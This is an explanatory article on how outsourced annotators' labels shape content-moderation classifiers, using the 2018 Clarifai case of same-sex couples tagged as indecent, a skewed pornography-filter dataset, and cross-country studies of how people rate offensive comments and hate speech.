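# Outsourced data labelling and the quality of moderation labels

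## How a contractor's label becomes a filter's decision

Data labelling means attaching labels to images or text so that a computer program can learn from them. Companies that host users' posts need many labels for content moderation, the screening of what people upload. Their staff cannot look at every post, so the companies train a moderation classifier, a model that predicts whether an item breaks a content rule, on items that people have already labelled "indecent" or "acceptable".

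Most annotators, the people who label the content, don't work directly for the company that orders the labels (the client). The client writes the rules for the job, called guidelines, and a contractor finds the annotators. Technology companies still outsource the vast majority of large-scale annotation and moderation to poorer countries, according to *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a study from GIZ, Germany's state-owned development agency. A filter trained on these labels reproduces the annotators' mistakes as well as their good judgement. One such mistake occurred in a 2018 project for the image-recognition company Clarifai, when contracted annotators in India labelled every picture of a same-sex couple "indecent".

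### One photograph, from guidelines to blocked post

In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a photo-sharing company wants to keep sexual images off its site. It instructs annotators to mark a picture "indecent" if it shows genitals or a sexual act and "acceptable" otherwise, and its guidelines list kissing and swimwear as acceptable. The company sends 100,000 pictures to an annotation firm, a business that employs annotators and sells their labels. One is a holiday photo of a couple kissing on a beach.

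At the firm, a team lead takes the annotators through the guidelines. For *Whose AI Dream?*, Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022) interviewed 25 annotators in India and found that this training usually lasts a few days, though firms in a hurry sometimes skip it. Two of the annotators said they had joined a project midway and learned the rules by sitting next to colleagues who had started earlier. Most of the 25 labelled street scenes for self-driving cars, so their experience may not match that of people who label pornography. Still, it suggests one way a misreading of the guidelines could spread among annotators.

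The beach picture now goes to several annotators, because a single annotator can make mistakes and clients want more than one opinion. AWS's *Enhanced data labeling*, the manual for Amazon's labelling service SageMaker Ground Truth, gives three annotators per image as the default. (Amazon closed Ground Truth to new customers on 30 July 2026, as The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk* reported, but the procedure is standard.) The simplest way to merge the answers is a majority vote, which AWS describes as one of the most common methods. If two annotators mark the beach picture "indecent" and the third marks it "acceptable", the picture enters the training set as "indecent" and the third annotator's answer stays in a folder of raw responses.

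In the next step, training, the classifier predicts a label for each picture in the set and adjusts its internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the existing labels. Afterwards it can give any new picture a score from 0 to 1. Some months later, another user posts a photo of a different couple kissing on a different beach, and the classifier gives it a score of 0.91.

The platform still has to turn that score into a decision. At Meta, the model only makes the prediction, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer, according to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022). Other software relies on a cut-off alone. The Coral Project's *talk-plugin-toxic-comments*, an add-on for website comment sections, rejects any comment whose toxicity score exceeds a threshold, which is 0.8 by default. With a cut-off like that, the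 photo-sharing company blocks the second beach picture, even though its own guidelines allow it.

### What the classifier learns

The classifier is trained on pictures and the annotators' labels, not the client's written guidelines, and is rewarded for predicting those labels. If annotators label beach kisses "indecent" even though the client's rule allows them, a classifier that followed the rule would score worse than one that copied the annotators. Even a classifier that predicted the labels perfectly would match the client's rule only as far as the annotators had applied it.

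Perspective API is a free comment-scoring service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, and will run until 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* presents it as a way to predict how other people in a conversation are likely to perceive a comment. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* explains that if 7 out of 10 annotators call a comment toxic, a model might put the likelihood that someone will find it toxic at 70%. This score does not measure whether the comment breaks a rule.

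Labels can fail to match a rule even when every annotator follows instructions. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) compared Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity with its annotation scheme. Under the definition, a toxic comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and also likely to make people leave the discussion. The scheme let annotators apply the label if a comment met either condition. A rude remark that was unlikely to make anyone leave could therefore go into the training data as toxic.

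Experimental evidence shows that the wording of the question matters too. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) made up four simple codes: a dress code, a school-meal policy, a rule on dogs in apartment buildings and a comment policy for a forum. For each code they took 2,000 images or texts and had 20 people label every item under each of two conditions. One group saw only factual questions, such as whether a meal was high in sugar, and the researchers counted a violation if a participant ticked any of the three features the code prohibited. The other group read the code and said directly whether the item broke it.

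The factual questions produced more violations in all four settings. The average gap was below 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 for meals and dogs. Telling people more about the purpose of the task did not close it. Classifiers trained on the factual labels also found violations more often than people who judged by the code. In moderation this is over-flagging, which means marking acceptable items as violations. The size of the effect on a real platform is unknown, because the codes were fictional and the effect was weak for forum comments, the setting closest to real moderation. Only 3.5% of comments got significantly different labels in the two conditions, against 37.8% of meals. But the two kinds of question did yield different classifiers from the same pictures, shown to people recruited in the same way, and a client who picks the cheaper question may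 not notice that this changes the classifier.

Automated labelling can extend the annotators' habits to items they haven't labelled. Ground Truth offers this as an option, in which a model learns from a first batch of human labels and then labels the items it scores with high confidence. AWS sets the accuracy threshold for images and text at 95% and defines accuracy as a match with the labels that human annotators would give, so a machine label that repeats their mistake counts as accurate.

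### Firms, crowd platforms and live moderators

Labels come mainly from annotation firms and crowd platforms. Annotation firms pay fixed salaries, supply the computers and, as Wang and colleagues explain, sell project management and quality control along with the labels. Crowd platforms are online marketplaces where clients post small tasks and pay workers per task. These crowd workers are independent contractors, and most get no training for the job, according to GIZ.

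The best-known platform was Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005. Kauffman (2026), who relied on it for a living, lists content moderation among its tasks in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*. In August 2026 Amazon announced that it would shut the platform for good on 30 September. It gave no specific reason, though TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) notes that AI systems had taken over some of the simple tasks.

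Clients had begun moving to firms well before that. In 2019 a New York Times reporter visited five offices of iMerit, an Indian annotation firm with more than 2,000 workers, some of whom labelled pornography and violent images for social networks' filters. The article, reprinted in The Irish Times as *Coughing, colonoscopies and porn*, says that firms give clients more control over how annotators learn and do the work. But it also shows that a client who ordered labels through Amazon's website could end up with salaried employees in India, because iMerit's staff worked on Ground Truth jobs.

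The choice of contractor determines the annotator pool, the people who label a dataset. All 25 annotators whom Wang and colleagues interviewed had degrees in technology or engineering. Firms recruited on campuses, and nearly half of the 25 had got their jobs through a friend, a classmate or an alumnus. People with such similar backgrounds may well share blind spots. A crowd platform can draw on a wider range of people, but the client knows less about who they are.

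Some training data come from everyday moderation rather than labelling projects. Moderators decide whether a live post stays up, and platforms later reuse those decisions as labels. Meta stated in November 2024 that it uses every reviewer's decision to train its technology. Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* that moderators at outsourcing companies in Africa produce training data in the same way.

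Labels taken from reviewers' decisions cover different items from commissioned labels. In a labelling project the client picks the items, whereas Meta's reviewers see posts that its systems have ranked by severity, speed of spread and likelihood of a violation. A reviewer may never see a harmless post that the classifier removes with high confidence, so there may be no decision to correct the classifier. Old decisions can also become outdated, since Meta revises its policies as language and social norms change.

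### Where the work is done, and by how many

Nobody has a good count of the people who label content for moderation filters, but where they work is clearer. GIZ names India, the Philippines and Kenya as dominant in the lower-paid part of the market. It puts the number of moderators in the Philippines who work for Western platforms in the tens of thousands, a figure it takes from a 2024 source without showing a calculation.

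Pidoux and colleagues found 17 major firms working in 43 of Africa's 55 countries, mostly for North American and European clients. Academics and members of the African Content Moderators Union built this map from desk research and the members' knowledge of the industry. It probably misses some firms because the industry is secretive. Their questionnaire on working conditions reached 81 people, far too few to estimate the size of the workforce. Annotators also work in richer countries and China. A researcher writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian institute, has interviewed ten workers in China and Australia so far.

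The World Bank's *Working Without Borders* (2023) estimated that between 154 and 435 million people worldwide do online gig work, a broad category that includes all sorts of freelance work as well as small paid tasks, as Casilli (2023) observed in *Does the World Really Have 435 Million Online Gig Workers?*. The low figure is based on website data about registered workers and excludes China. The high figure is extrapolated from a web survey in 17 countries and includes people who work less than ten hours a week; only about 132.5 million are main gig workers, who depend on gig work for a substantial share of their income. The World Bank warns that no reliable data sources exist.

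The range has since been used as a count of annotators. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* attributes to the World Bank an estimate of 150 to 430 million "data laborers", but the bank was estimating all online gig work. The World Bank's *Can Poor, Vulnerable, and Low-Skilled Workers Also Access Digital Jobs?* gives a narrower figure of almost 156 million people in microwork, which means any small digital task done over the internet, not just annotation. That figure is also higher than the bank's own low estimate for all online gig work, so the two are consistent only if the microwork figure is based on survey data.

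In an August 2026 interview, Democracy Now!'s *Exploited Data Workers in the Global South*, Antonio Casilli, a sociologist who studies this workforce, said it probably numbered 160 million in 2021. Casilli thinks it has grown since, but is "a bit suspicious" of the World Bank's estimates. None of these sources counts moderation separately.

### Random error and shared error

In the cases that follow, a label is wrong if it breaks the client's written rule, unless otherwise noted. Personal taste would not work as the standard. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments, so the number of errors would depend on whose taste was used. Guidelines that list kissing as acceptable settle how to label the beach picture, but written rules leave some items open. The apartment code in the experiment by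 Balagopalan and colleagues mentioned large dogs, and two careful people can disagree about whether a given dog is large without either being wrong.

A random error is a wrong label that other annotators are unlikely to repeat on the same item, such as one caused by tiredness or a misclick. A shared error is a wrong label that most annotators in the pool give to the same kind of item, perhaps because they all misread the guidelines or all find the content offensive.

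Majority voting works well on random errors. Suppose each annotator errs on 10% of items, independently of the others. A majority of three is wrong if all three err (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) or if exactly two do (3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027), a total probability of 2.8%. With five annotators, the error rate falls to about 0.9%.

Suppose that 80% of the pool would tag a beach kiss as indecent, and that the firm picks three annotators at random. The probability that all three tag it as indecent is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, and the probability that exactly two do is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.384. The majority vote is therefore "indecent" 89.6% of the time. With five annotators, this rises to 94.2%.

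| Chance that one annotator gives the wrong label | Majority of three wrong | Majority of five wrong | Majority of eleven wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | 0.03% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 7.8% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 75.3% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 94.2% | 98.8% |

Extra votes pull the result towards the client's rule when annotators are wrong less than half the time, but entrench the pool's error when they are wrong more often than that. The top rows somewhat overstate the benefit of extra votes, because real annotators with the same training tend to get the same difficult items wrong, so their errors are not independent.

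More sophisticated ways of merging the votes do not solve this problem. Ground Truth's default method gives more weight to annotators it estimates to be more accurate, but because it has no answer key, it has to infer accuracy from the annotators' own labels. On beach kisses, only one annotator in five follows the guidelines, so that annotator looks unreliable.

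## Same-sex couples tagged as indecent at Clarifai, 2018

Annotators in India seem to have made much the same mistake on real photographs as in the invented example of the beach kiss. Cade Metz reported the case in *Using A.I. to Find Bias in A.I.* (The New York Times, 30 June 2021). In 2018 Clarifai, a start-up in New York, was building a filter for explicit images and sent millions of photographs to workers in India to tag the explicit ones. Liz O'Sullivan and her team at Clarifai found that the workers had classified all images of same-sex couples as indecent. The newspaper's explanation was that gay relationships were still illegal in India and that the workers had classified the photographs as they saw fit.

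O'Sullivan gave Aatresh and Hoffer more detail in *Artificial Intelligence’s Past, Present, and Future*, an undated interview for the Harvard Political Review. Clarifai had expected labels in the style of American film ratings, such as G (suitable for everyone) and PG (parental guidance). Instead, pictures of fully clothed same-sex couples holding hands or kissing came back labelled X-rated.

Whether the couples were clothed matters, because "all images of same-sex couples" could include pornographic ones, which a filter for explicit images should catch. Flagging clothed couples holding hands is clearly over-flagging under almost any rule about explicit images. The film ratings may also have made the labellers' job harder, since the line between G and PG depends on what American parents will accept, but unfamiliarity with the scale would not by itself explain rating a G image as X.

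### Indian law and Indian opinion

The legal part of the explanation is roughly right. Section 377 of the Indian Penal Code of 1860 made some consensual sex between adults a crime. In September 2018, India's Supreme Court ruled unanimously in Navtej Singh Johar that this was unconstitutional, as McGoldrick explains in *Challenging the Constitutionality of Restrictions on Same Sex Sexual Relations*. "Still illegal" was therefore accurate only if the annotators did the work before the ruling, and the newspaper gives only the year 2018 for the project.

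The section also punished sexual acts, not relationships. A photograph of two clothed men holding hands showed nothing it prohibited, so an annotator applying Indian law would have had no reason to label it X-rated. The law is better evidence of the attitudes the annotators grew up with than of a rule they followed.

Those attitudes were hostile enough in 2018 to make the explanation plausible. In the survey closest in time, CSDS-Lokniti, a think tank in Delhi, and Azim Premji University questioned 24,092 voters in 12 states in September and October 2018, according to Equaldex's *Same-sex relationships should be accepted*. ThePrint, an Indian news site, reported that more than half disapproved of recognition for same-sex relationships.

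The Pew Research Center, an American polling institute, has asked Indians about homosexuality several times. In *The Global Divide on Homosexuality Persists*, Poushter and Kent (2020) describe a 22-point rise in acceptance in about five years, and Pew's *Topline questionnaire* (2020) gives the full answers. Pew later asked about same-sex marriage, and ThePrint's *53% Indians in favour of legalising same-sex marriage, shows Pew survey* gives the results. The newest figure is from early 2025, when Pew asked people in 25 countries about the morality of nine behaviours. MambaOnline's *Almost Half of South Africans Believe Homosexuality Is Morally Wrong* includes the result for India.

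| Fieldwork | Question | Answers in India |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2013–14 | Should society accept homosexuality? | 15% yes, 68% no |
| September–October 2018 | Recognition of same-sex relationships | More than half disapproved |
| 2019 | Should society accept homosexuality? | 37% yes, 37% no |
| 2023 | Legal same-sex marriage | 53% in favour, 43% against |
| Early 2025 | Is homosexuality morally unacceptable? | 59% yes |

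Only the question about acceptance appears twice, so those two rows are the only ones that show a trend, and in 2019 another 26% gave no answer. The last two rows can be consistent because people can support a legal right to something they consider wrong. The Supreme Court declined to legalise same-sex marriage in October 2023. These numbers are weak evidence that annotators hired today would label the photographs very differently.

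It is also unclear how closely annotators resemble the people in these surveys. The Indian annotators whom Wang and colleagues interviewed all had degrees, and Poushter and Kent found that people with more education were more accepting in most of the 34 countries they covered. This suggests that a team of graduates would be more accepting than the public. But ThePrint took the 12-state survey as evidence that acceptance in India is not an urban or elite phenomenon, in which case a degree may make little difference.

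Many people outside India also disapprove of homosexuality. In the 2025 survey, 39% of American adults called it morally wrong (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, 2026, *In 25-Country Survey, Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens...*). The polling company Ipsos (2026) asked the survey question closest to Clarifai's photographs, which was about LGBT people kissing or holding hands in public. In the United States, 38% supported this and 24% opposed it, while in Türkiye 57% opposed it. Ipsos did not survey India.

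Opinion on homosexuality differs widely even among the countries that do most of the lower-paid labelling. In 2019, 73% of people in the Philippines thought that society should accept it, against 37% in India and 14% in Kenya. A client who picks a contractor on price could end up with annotators from any of these countries, though only a direct comparison of labels can show whether the labels differ as much as public opinion does.

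### Why "all" is hard to explain by attitudes alone

Suppose that 68% of the annotators disapproved of homosexuality, as in the least tolerant of the Indian surveys, and that they, and no others, marked every same-sex couple as indecent. Suppose too that Clarifai sent each picture to three random annotators and took the majority vote. About 24% of the pictures of same-sex couples would then have been labelled acceptable. With the 2025 figure of 59% disapproval, more than a third would have been labelled acceptable.

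These assumptions favour the explanation, because many people who disapprove of homosexuality could still see that a picture of two people holding hands contains no nudity. For every such picture to be tagged as indecent, something must have made the labels consistent. A team lead may have ruled that such pictures were indecent and passed the ruling on in training. Annotators who joined late could have copied those around them. Or perhaps only a handful of people labelled the pictures, and all of them happened to disapprove.

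"All" may simply mean "nearly all of the ones we looked at". Nobody has published how many of the millions of photographs showed same-sex couples, or how many of those O'Sullivan's team checked.

### How good the evidence is

O'Sullivan was in a good position to know what labels came back from India. She was Clarifai's head of annotations, according to *Liz O’Sullivan*, a profile from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. She had little reason to protect the company, which she left in 2019 in protest at its work on autonomous weapons. By the time of both accounts she had joined Parity, a company that helps clients find bias in their models, and the episode is good publicity for that service. In the Harvard interview she called it "the story I always tell". Stories tend to get tidier when people tell them often, and the newspaper published this one three years after the event.

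The second account agrees with the first on the main point, but it comes from the same person, so it isn't independent confirmation. Clarifai did not respond to the newspaper. No one has published the guidelines, the photographs or the labels, and neither account includes an annotator's version. The explanation for the labels is therefore the client's inference. O'Sullivan and the newspaper both attribute the labels to the situation in India, but neither reports that anyone asked the annotators.

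The annotation firm is also unknown. The Irish Times reported in 2019 that O'Sullivan had worked closely with iMerit on projects that involved pornography and violence, but the article doesn't mention the same-sex couples. O'Sullivan told Aatresh and Hoffer that Clarifai had annotators all over the world, and their account doesn't connect iMerit with these labels either.

Without the guidelines, it is hard to be sure that the labels broke the client's written rule. If the guidelines defined explicit images by nudity and sexual acts, the annotators broke them. If they only asked for "indecent" pictures, the annotators interpreted the word in a way the client had not foreseen. The newspaper said that the workers classified pictures as they saw fit, which suggests the second possibility. Unclear guidelines are a serious alternative to culture as an explanation for the labels.

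In *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator*, Ahmad argues that clients are too quick to blame mistakes on culture. She spent a year at the Oxford Internet Institute interviewing Indian moderators, managers at the firms that employ them and policy specialists at American platforms. She found allegations of cultural bias "largely unsupported" and noticed a double standard, in which people blame an Indian moderator's mistake on culture but blame disagreements among moderators in general on complicated rules or poor training.

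Ahmad's own material fits this argument least well on sexual content. She concedes that Indian moderators' training in this area sometimes fell short. One of her interviewees, a moderator at a large video platform, said the platform had removed its entire India team because the team treated clothed women as too sexual. Ahmad also cites research by Sarah Roberts, a professor at UCLA, in which an interviewee complained that Indian moderators kept removing pictures of people in bikinis even though the guidelines allowed them. Like O'Sullivan's account, both stories come from people who received the work rather than those who did it. Still, three similar complaints from different workplaces make it more likely that something of the kind happened at Clarifai.

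Another possible explanation is that some annotators had a low threshold for anything romantic or revealing, since neither the clothed women nor the people in bikinis were same-sex couples. If the annotators had also marked photographs of a man and a woman as X-rated when they were equally clothed and kissing in the same way, the problem would have been their view of kissing rather than their view of gay people. O'Sullivan mentions only same-sex couples, which implies that photographs of other couples were not marked as X-rated, but neither account gives the labels for those photographs.

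The newspaper did not report whether Clarifai corrected the labels or trained a model on them, so there is no evidence that the mistake ever blocked anyone's picture. Most likely, the annotators marked many harmless pictures of same-sex couples as indecent, and attitudes to homosexuality were a major reason. It is less certain that they marked all such pictures this way, or that they did so because homosexuality was illegal.

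### Correct labels on a lopsided set of pictures

A year earlier, Clarifai had a different problem with the same kind of filter, one that involved no annotators in India. Deborah Raji, then a 21-year-old intern, was helping to train a model to recognise explicit images. According to *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (Metz, 2021), the training data consisted of thousands of photographs from pornography sites and thousands of harmless ones bought from stock photo services. White people dominated the stock photographs but not the pornography, and the system was learning to identify Black people as pornographic. In a later TIME profile, *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*, she recalls that the model disproportionately flagged harmless pictures of people of colour.

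In this dataset, a picture's source more or less determined its label. Every label could be correct, since the pornography was explicit and the stock photographs were harmless, and the filter would still go wrong. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the training set has 1,000 pornographic pictures, of which 400 show people of colour, and 1,000 stock photographs, of which only 100 do.

| People in the picture | Pornographic | Harmless | Share pornographic |
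|---|---|---|---|
| People of colour | 400 | 100 | 80% |
| White people | 600 | 900 | 40% |

Here skin colour helps a classifier to predict the labels. Suppose a new picture is hard to judge, such as a close-up of a bare shoulder, and its features other than skin colour are equally common in both halves of the training set. The best guess is then 0.8 if the shoulder belongs to a person of colour and 0.4 if it belongs to a white person. With a cut-off of 0.5, the filter blocks the first picture and lets the second through. Skin colour would matter much less in a picture with plain nudity or none, because the classifier would have stronger clues.

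The evidence for Raji's finding has some of the same weaknesses as the evidence for the 2018 case. It rests mainly on a former employee's recollection, and neither Metz nor TIME gives the racial make-up of the two sets of pictures or the filter's error rates. (Metz does report that more than 80% of the faces in another Clarifai dataset, used for facial recognition, were of white people.) Clarifai's chief executive, Matt Zeiler, told Metz that measuring bias was "an important step", but his statement was about facial recognition and did not address the pornography filter. The company did not respond to TIME. Raji's explanation is stronger than the 2018 one in one respect, because it does not depend on guessing what anybody was thinking. If the two sets differed as Raji describes, skin colour would have helped a classifier tell them apart.

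Metz attributes the bias in the data to the people who chose the pictures, mostly white men who did not realise it was there. By Raji's account, however, at least some colleagues heard about the problem and decided that fixing it was not worth the effort. She told TIME that when she asked for more diverse data, the answer was that getting any data was hard enough without "making more complex choices".

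The two cases show the difference between biased labels and a biased choice of data. Labels are biased when annotators mark one kind of item more harshly than the client's rule requires. The choice of data is biased when the labels are right but one group appears more often among the violations, or less often among the harmless items, than it will when the filter is in use. Both biases train the classifier to treat a harmless feature as a sign of indecency, and a user whose holiday picture is removed can't tell which one caused it.

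The two problems need nearly opposite remedies. Relabelling all 2,000 pictures in the invented dataset perfectly would not change any number in the table, so the client would have to add harmless pictures of people of colour. In the 2018 case, the existing pictures needed new labels. Adding pictures of same-sex couples would have made matters worse if they had gone to the same annotators, who would presumably have marked them as indecent too. Spot checks of individual labels could have revealed the mistake in the 2018 case, but would have revealed nothing wrong with Raji's dataset.

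A dataset can have both problems at once. O'Sullivan told Aatresh and Hoffer that scraping pictures from the internet was normal practice at the time. If a company collected its pictures of same-sex couples mainly from pornography sites, most of them would be correctly labelled "indecent", and the filter could learn from those correct labels to block same-sex couples. The clothed couples in O'Sullivan's account show that this can't fully explain what happened in 2018. But a client who responded only by moving the work to annotators in another country might get better labels and still end up with a filter that blocked the beach kiss.

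## The same comments labelled in 21 countries

Neither account of the Clarifai project mentions a second team in another country that labelled the same photographs, so the case can't show how much the annotators' location mattered. Research on written comments provides better evidence. Davani, Díaz and colleagues, three researchers at Google and one at the Distributed AI Research Institute, had 4,309 people in 21 countries judge comments from a single English-language collection. They published the results in *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (December 2023) and *D3CODE* (April 2024), named after the dataset.

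The 4,554 comments came from two datasets that Jigsaw had released with toxicity labels. Half were drawn at random from comments that Jigsaw's annotators had tended to disagree on. Another 40% mentioned a group defined by gender, sexual orientation or religion, and the remaining 10% expressed moral sentiments. The comments were therefore far more contentious than those in an ordinary comment section.

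Each participant rated 40 comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". Five of the 40 were harmless controls, such as "Ditto to everything said here", and the researchers excluded anyone who found one of them offensive. At least three people in each of eight regions rated each comment. All participants came through the same online survey platform and described their English as highly proficient. Some regions included very few countries. Ghana and Nigeria represented all of sub-Saharan Africa, and the Indian region consisted of 444 people in India and 110 in Singapore.

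Half the participants saw a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and insults against a person or group, while the other half used their own idea of what was offensive. Afterwards everyone filled in a 36-statement questionnaire that measures six moral concerns: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity.

### Differences between regions

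Participants in the Arab countries gave the highest average rating, 1.19 on a scale where 0 meant "not offensive at all", followed by those in Latin America with 1.13. Oceania and the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam) had the lowest, both 0.80. The difference was statistically significant for 25 of the 28 pairs of regions, and it remained when Davani and colleagues controlled for age, gender or social status. The three exceptions were Western Europe with North America, sub-Saharan Africa with the Indian region, and Oceania with the Sinosphere.

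With roughly 150,000 ratings, however, even a small difference can be statistically significant. The highest and lowest regions are 0.39 of a step apart on the scale. Within each of those regions, the standard deviation of the ratings, a measure of their spread, is about 1.2 to 1.5 steps.

Individual countries differed more than regions did. Egypt, Brazil, India and Argentina averaged above 1.2, while China averaged below 0.6. The Chinese pool was unusual because about two-thirds of its members were between 30 and 50 years old, but the regional differences remained when the researchers left China out. India's high average fits the Clarifai story, although rating a comment as offensive is a very different task from tagging a photograph as indecent.

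The definition slightly reduced the differences between regions. The F statistic, which compares the variation between regions with the variation that chance would produce, was 18.95 for participants without a definition and 15.22 for those with one, about a fifth lower. This is weak evidence of what a client's guidelines could achieve, because the definition described only the top of the scale and didn't help participants choose between the two lowest points.

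Moral values accounted for part of the regional differences in ratings. Davani and colleagues used mediation analysis, which tests whether one factor affects another by way of a third. They found that region predicted people's scores for care and purity, and that those scores accounted for some of the effect of region on the ratings.

The researchers then split each person's care score into the national average and that person's distance from it. People who scored one point above their national average rated comments 0.14 points more offensive. The estimated effect of the national average was nearly twice as large, at 0.27, but it was not statistically significant, probably because there were only 21 countries to compare. For purity, both estimates were 0.05, and again only the individual one was significant. The researchers concluded that ratings depend mainly on individuals' values rather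 than on the norms of their countries, which is a stronger claim than these results support.

### Why country and region explain so little of the variance

Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5% of the variance in the ratings, country for 2.9% and region for 0.7%. The rest presumably reflects the comments themselves and noise. Salminen and others had reported a similar pattern in a 2018 paper that Davani and colleagues cite, *Online hate interpretation varies by country, but more by individual*.

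The shares for country and region measure only whether a place is stricter on average, across all comments. Where annotators live could matter more than these shares suggest, because a place can be average overall and still treat one kind of comment very differently.

Suppose two pools of annotators label the same 1,000 comments. For 980 of them, 30% of each pool would say "offensive". The other 20 mention same-sex couples, and 80% of the first pool would call each one offensive, compared with 20% of the second. Overall, the first pool says "offensive" 31.0% of the time and the second 29.8%, so the choice of pool explains less than 0.02% of the variance in individual labels. But if three annotators decide each comment's label by majority vote, the first pool will mark about 18 of the 20 as offensive and the second about two.

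The annotator pool also matters more when a client averages several people's ratings. If the annotators all come from one country, averaging partly cancels out their personal differences but not what they have in common. With eleven annotators, the individual part of the variance falls from 39.5 to 3.6 (39.5 divided by 11), which is as much as country and region contribute together.

### The comments that divided the regions most

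Davani and colleagues took the majority answer in each region and calculated the spread of these answers across regions. The regions disagreed most about comments that named social groups, where the average spread was 0.47. It was 0.41 for comments drawn at random from contentious material and 0.31 for comments with moral sentiments.

One of the most divisive comments asked whether growing American support for adultery, abortion, same-sex marriage and "even theft" changes God's law. Majorities in the Arab, Indian, Latin American and North American pools called it offensive, while majorities in Oceania, the Sinosphere, sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. North America was on the same side as the Arab countries, and Ghana and Nigeria were on the same side as Western Europe, so the split was not simply between rich and poor countries.

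People who called this comment offensive may have objected to different things. A supporter of same-sex marriage may resent seeing it listed next to theft, while a religious reader may dislike the flippant tone about God's law. A client who receives only the labels could not tell these objections apart.

A single comment is weak evidence because a region's majority could rest on just three people. If every region chose its label by tossing a coin, the regions would split four against four on 27% of comments. The averages for whole categories are more reliable because they draw on many comments, such as the more than 1,800 that named social groups.

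### Agreement within a region and across regions

An average rating can't show whether the people in a region share a view. Two regions could have the same average but object to different comments, which may be true of Oceania and the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues therefore measured how much people agreed with others in their own region and with people elsewhere. Both measures correct for chance, so 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Dividing the first by the second gives a ratio that is above 1 when people agree more with their own region than with outsiders.

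| Region | Agreement within the region | Agreement with other regions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.14 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| North America | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.31 |
| Western Europe | 0.14 | 0.11 | 1.22 |
| Arab countries | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.17 |
| Latin America | 0.13 | 0.11 | 1.15 |
| Oceania | 0.12 | 0.10 | 1.15 |
| Indian region | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Sinosphere | 0.09 | 0.09 | 1.00 |

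Agreement was poor everywhere, partly because the researchers had picked many contentious comments. The top three ratios have the strongest statistical support, because they remained significant after a correction for the number of tests.

The Indian region's ratio was not significantly above 1. People in this group agreed with one another hardly more than with everyone else, which is evidence against a strong shared standard for comments in general. They could still share one on a particular subject, such as same-sex couples, just as a small share of the variance can hide a large difference on 20 comments. A fifth of the group lived in Singapore.

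The researchers repeated the calculation with participants grouped by their moral values instead of their region. One of the six moral groups had the highest ratio of all, 1.46, and another had the lowest, 0.75, but the other four were all within 0.05 of 1. Region was usually better than moral values at identifying people who shared a view, which fits poorly with the first paper's heavy emphasis on individual values.

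### Which regions Perspective API resembled

Davani and colleagues also compared each region's majority votes with scores from Jigsaw's Perspective API. The scores correlated best with votes from Latin America and the Arab countries, and worst with votes from Oceania and the Sinosphere. The researchers suggest that the high correlations may be due to how crowd workers are recruited, since they come largely from the Global South.

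This is a conjecture, because they give no figures on where Jigsaw's annotators lived. One of their results fits it badly. If recruitment were the reason, Jigsaw's original labels should resemble labels from the Global South at least as closely as the model's scores do. But they single out sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America and Western Europe as the regions whose labels correlate with the original ones.

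Differences in strictness might explain part of the pattern, regardless of how participants were recruited. A pool that finds few comments offensive gives most of them the same rating, which leaves little variation for the model's scores to match. Oceania and the Sinosphere had the lowest ratings and the lowest correlations. The comparison is also imprecise because Perspective predicts toxicity, while the participants judged offensiveness.

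### Hate speech, memes and chatbot replies

Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) also found national differences, using different material. In *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations*, they had people in the United States, Britain, Australia, Singapore and South Africa label the same posts as hate speech or not. Of the 1,580 posts in their dataset, CREHate, 980 came from an existing dataset and they collected the other 600 from the four countries outside the United States, so the material was not purely American.

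All five countries agreed on only 56.2% of the posts, and the two countries furthest apart gave different labels to 26%. Lee and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to different readings of sarcasm and to annotators' personal bias on divisive topics. Two groups of Australians would also disagree about some of the posts for these reasons, so we can't attribute the 26% to nationality without knowing how often groups from the same country disagree.

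*Multi3Hate* (Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher, 2025) provides such a baseline for a different set of items, 300 English memes. The researchers translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. In the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China, at least five native speakers per country labelled each meme in their own language. Everyone received a definition of hate speech and examples. The researchers then compared the countries' majority labels with those of random groups drawn from annotators of all five nationalities.

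On average, two random groups agreed on 79% of the memes, and two countries agreed on 74%. Nationality therefore added about five percentage points of disagreement, and most of the disagreement between countries would have occurred without it. Nationality added much more for some pairs, such as the United States and India, which agreed on only 67%. The United States and Germany agreed on 78%, about the same as random groups.

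Agreement was lowest on LGBTQ+ memes, at 61% on average and only 42% between the United States and China, which is below the 50% expected from coin tosses. But the category covered one of the dataset's 15 topics, transgender people, so it probably contained only about 20 memes. It also has no random-group baseline of its own.

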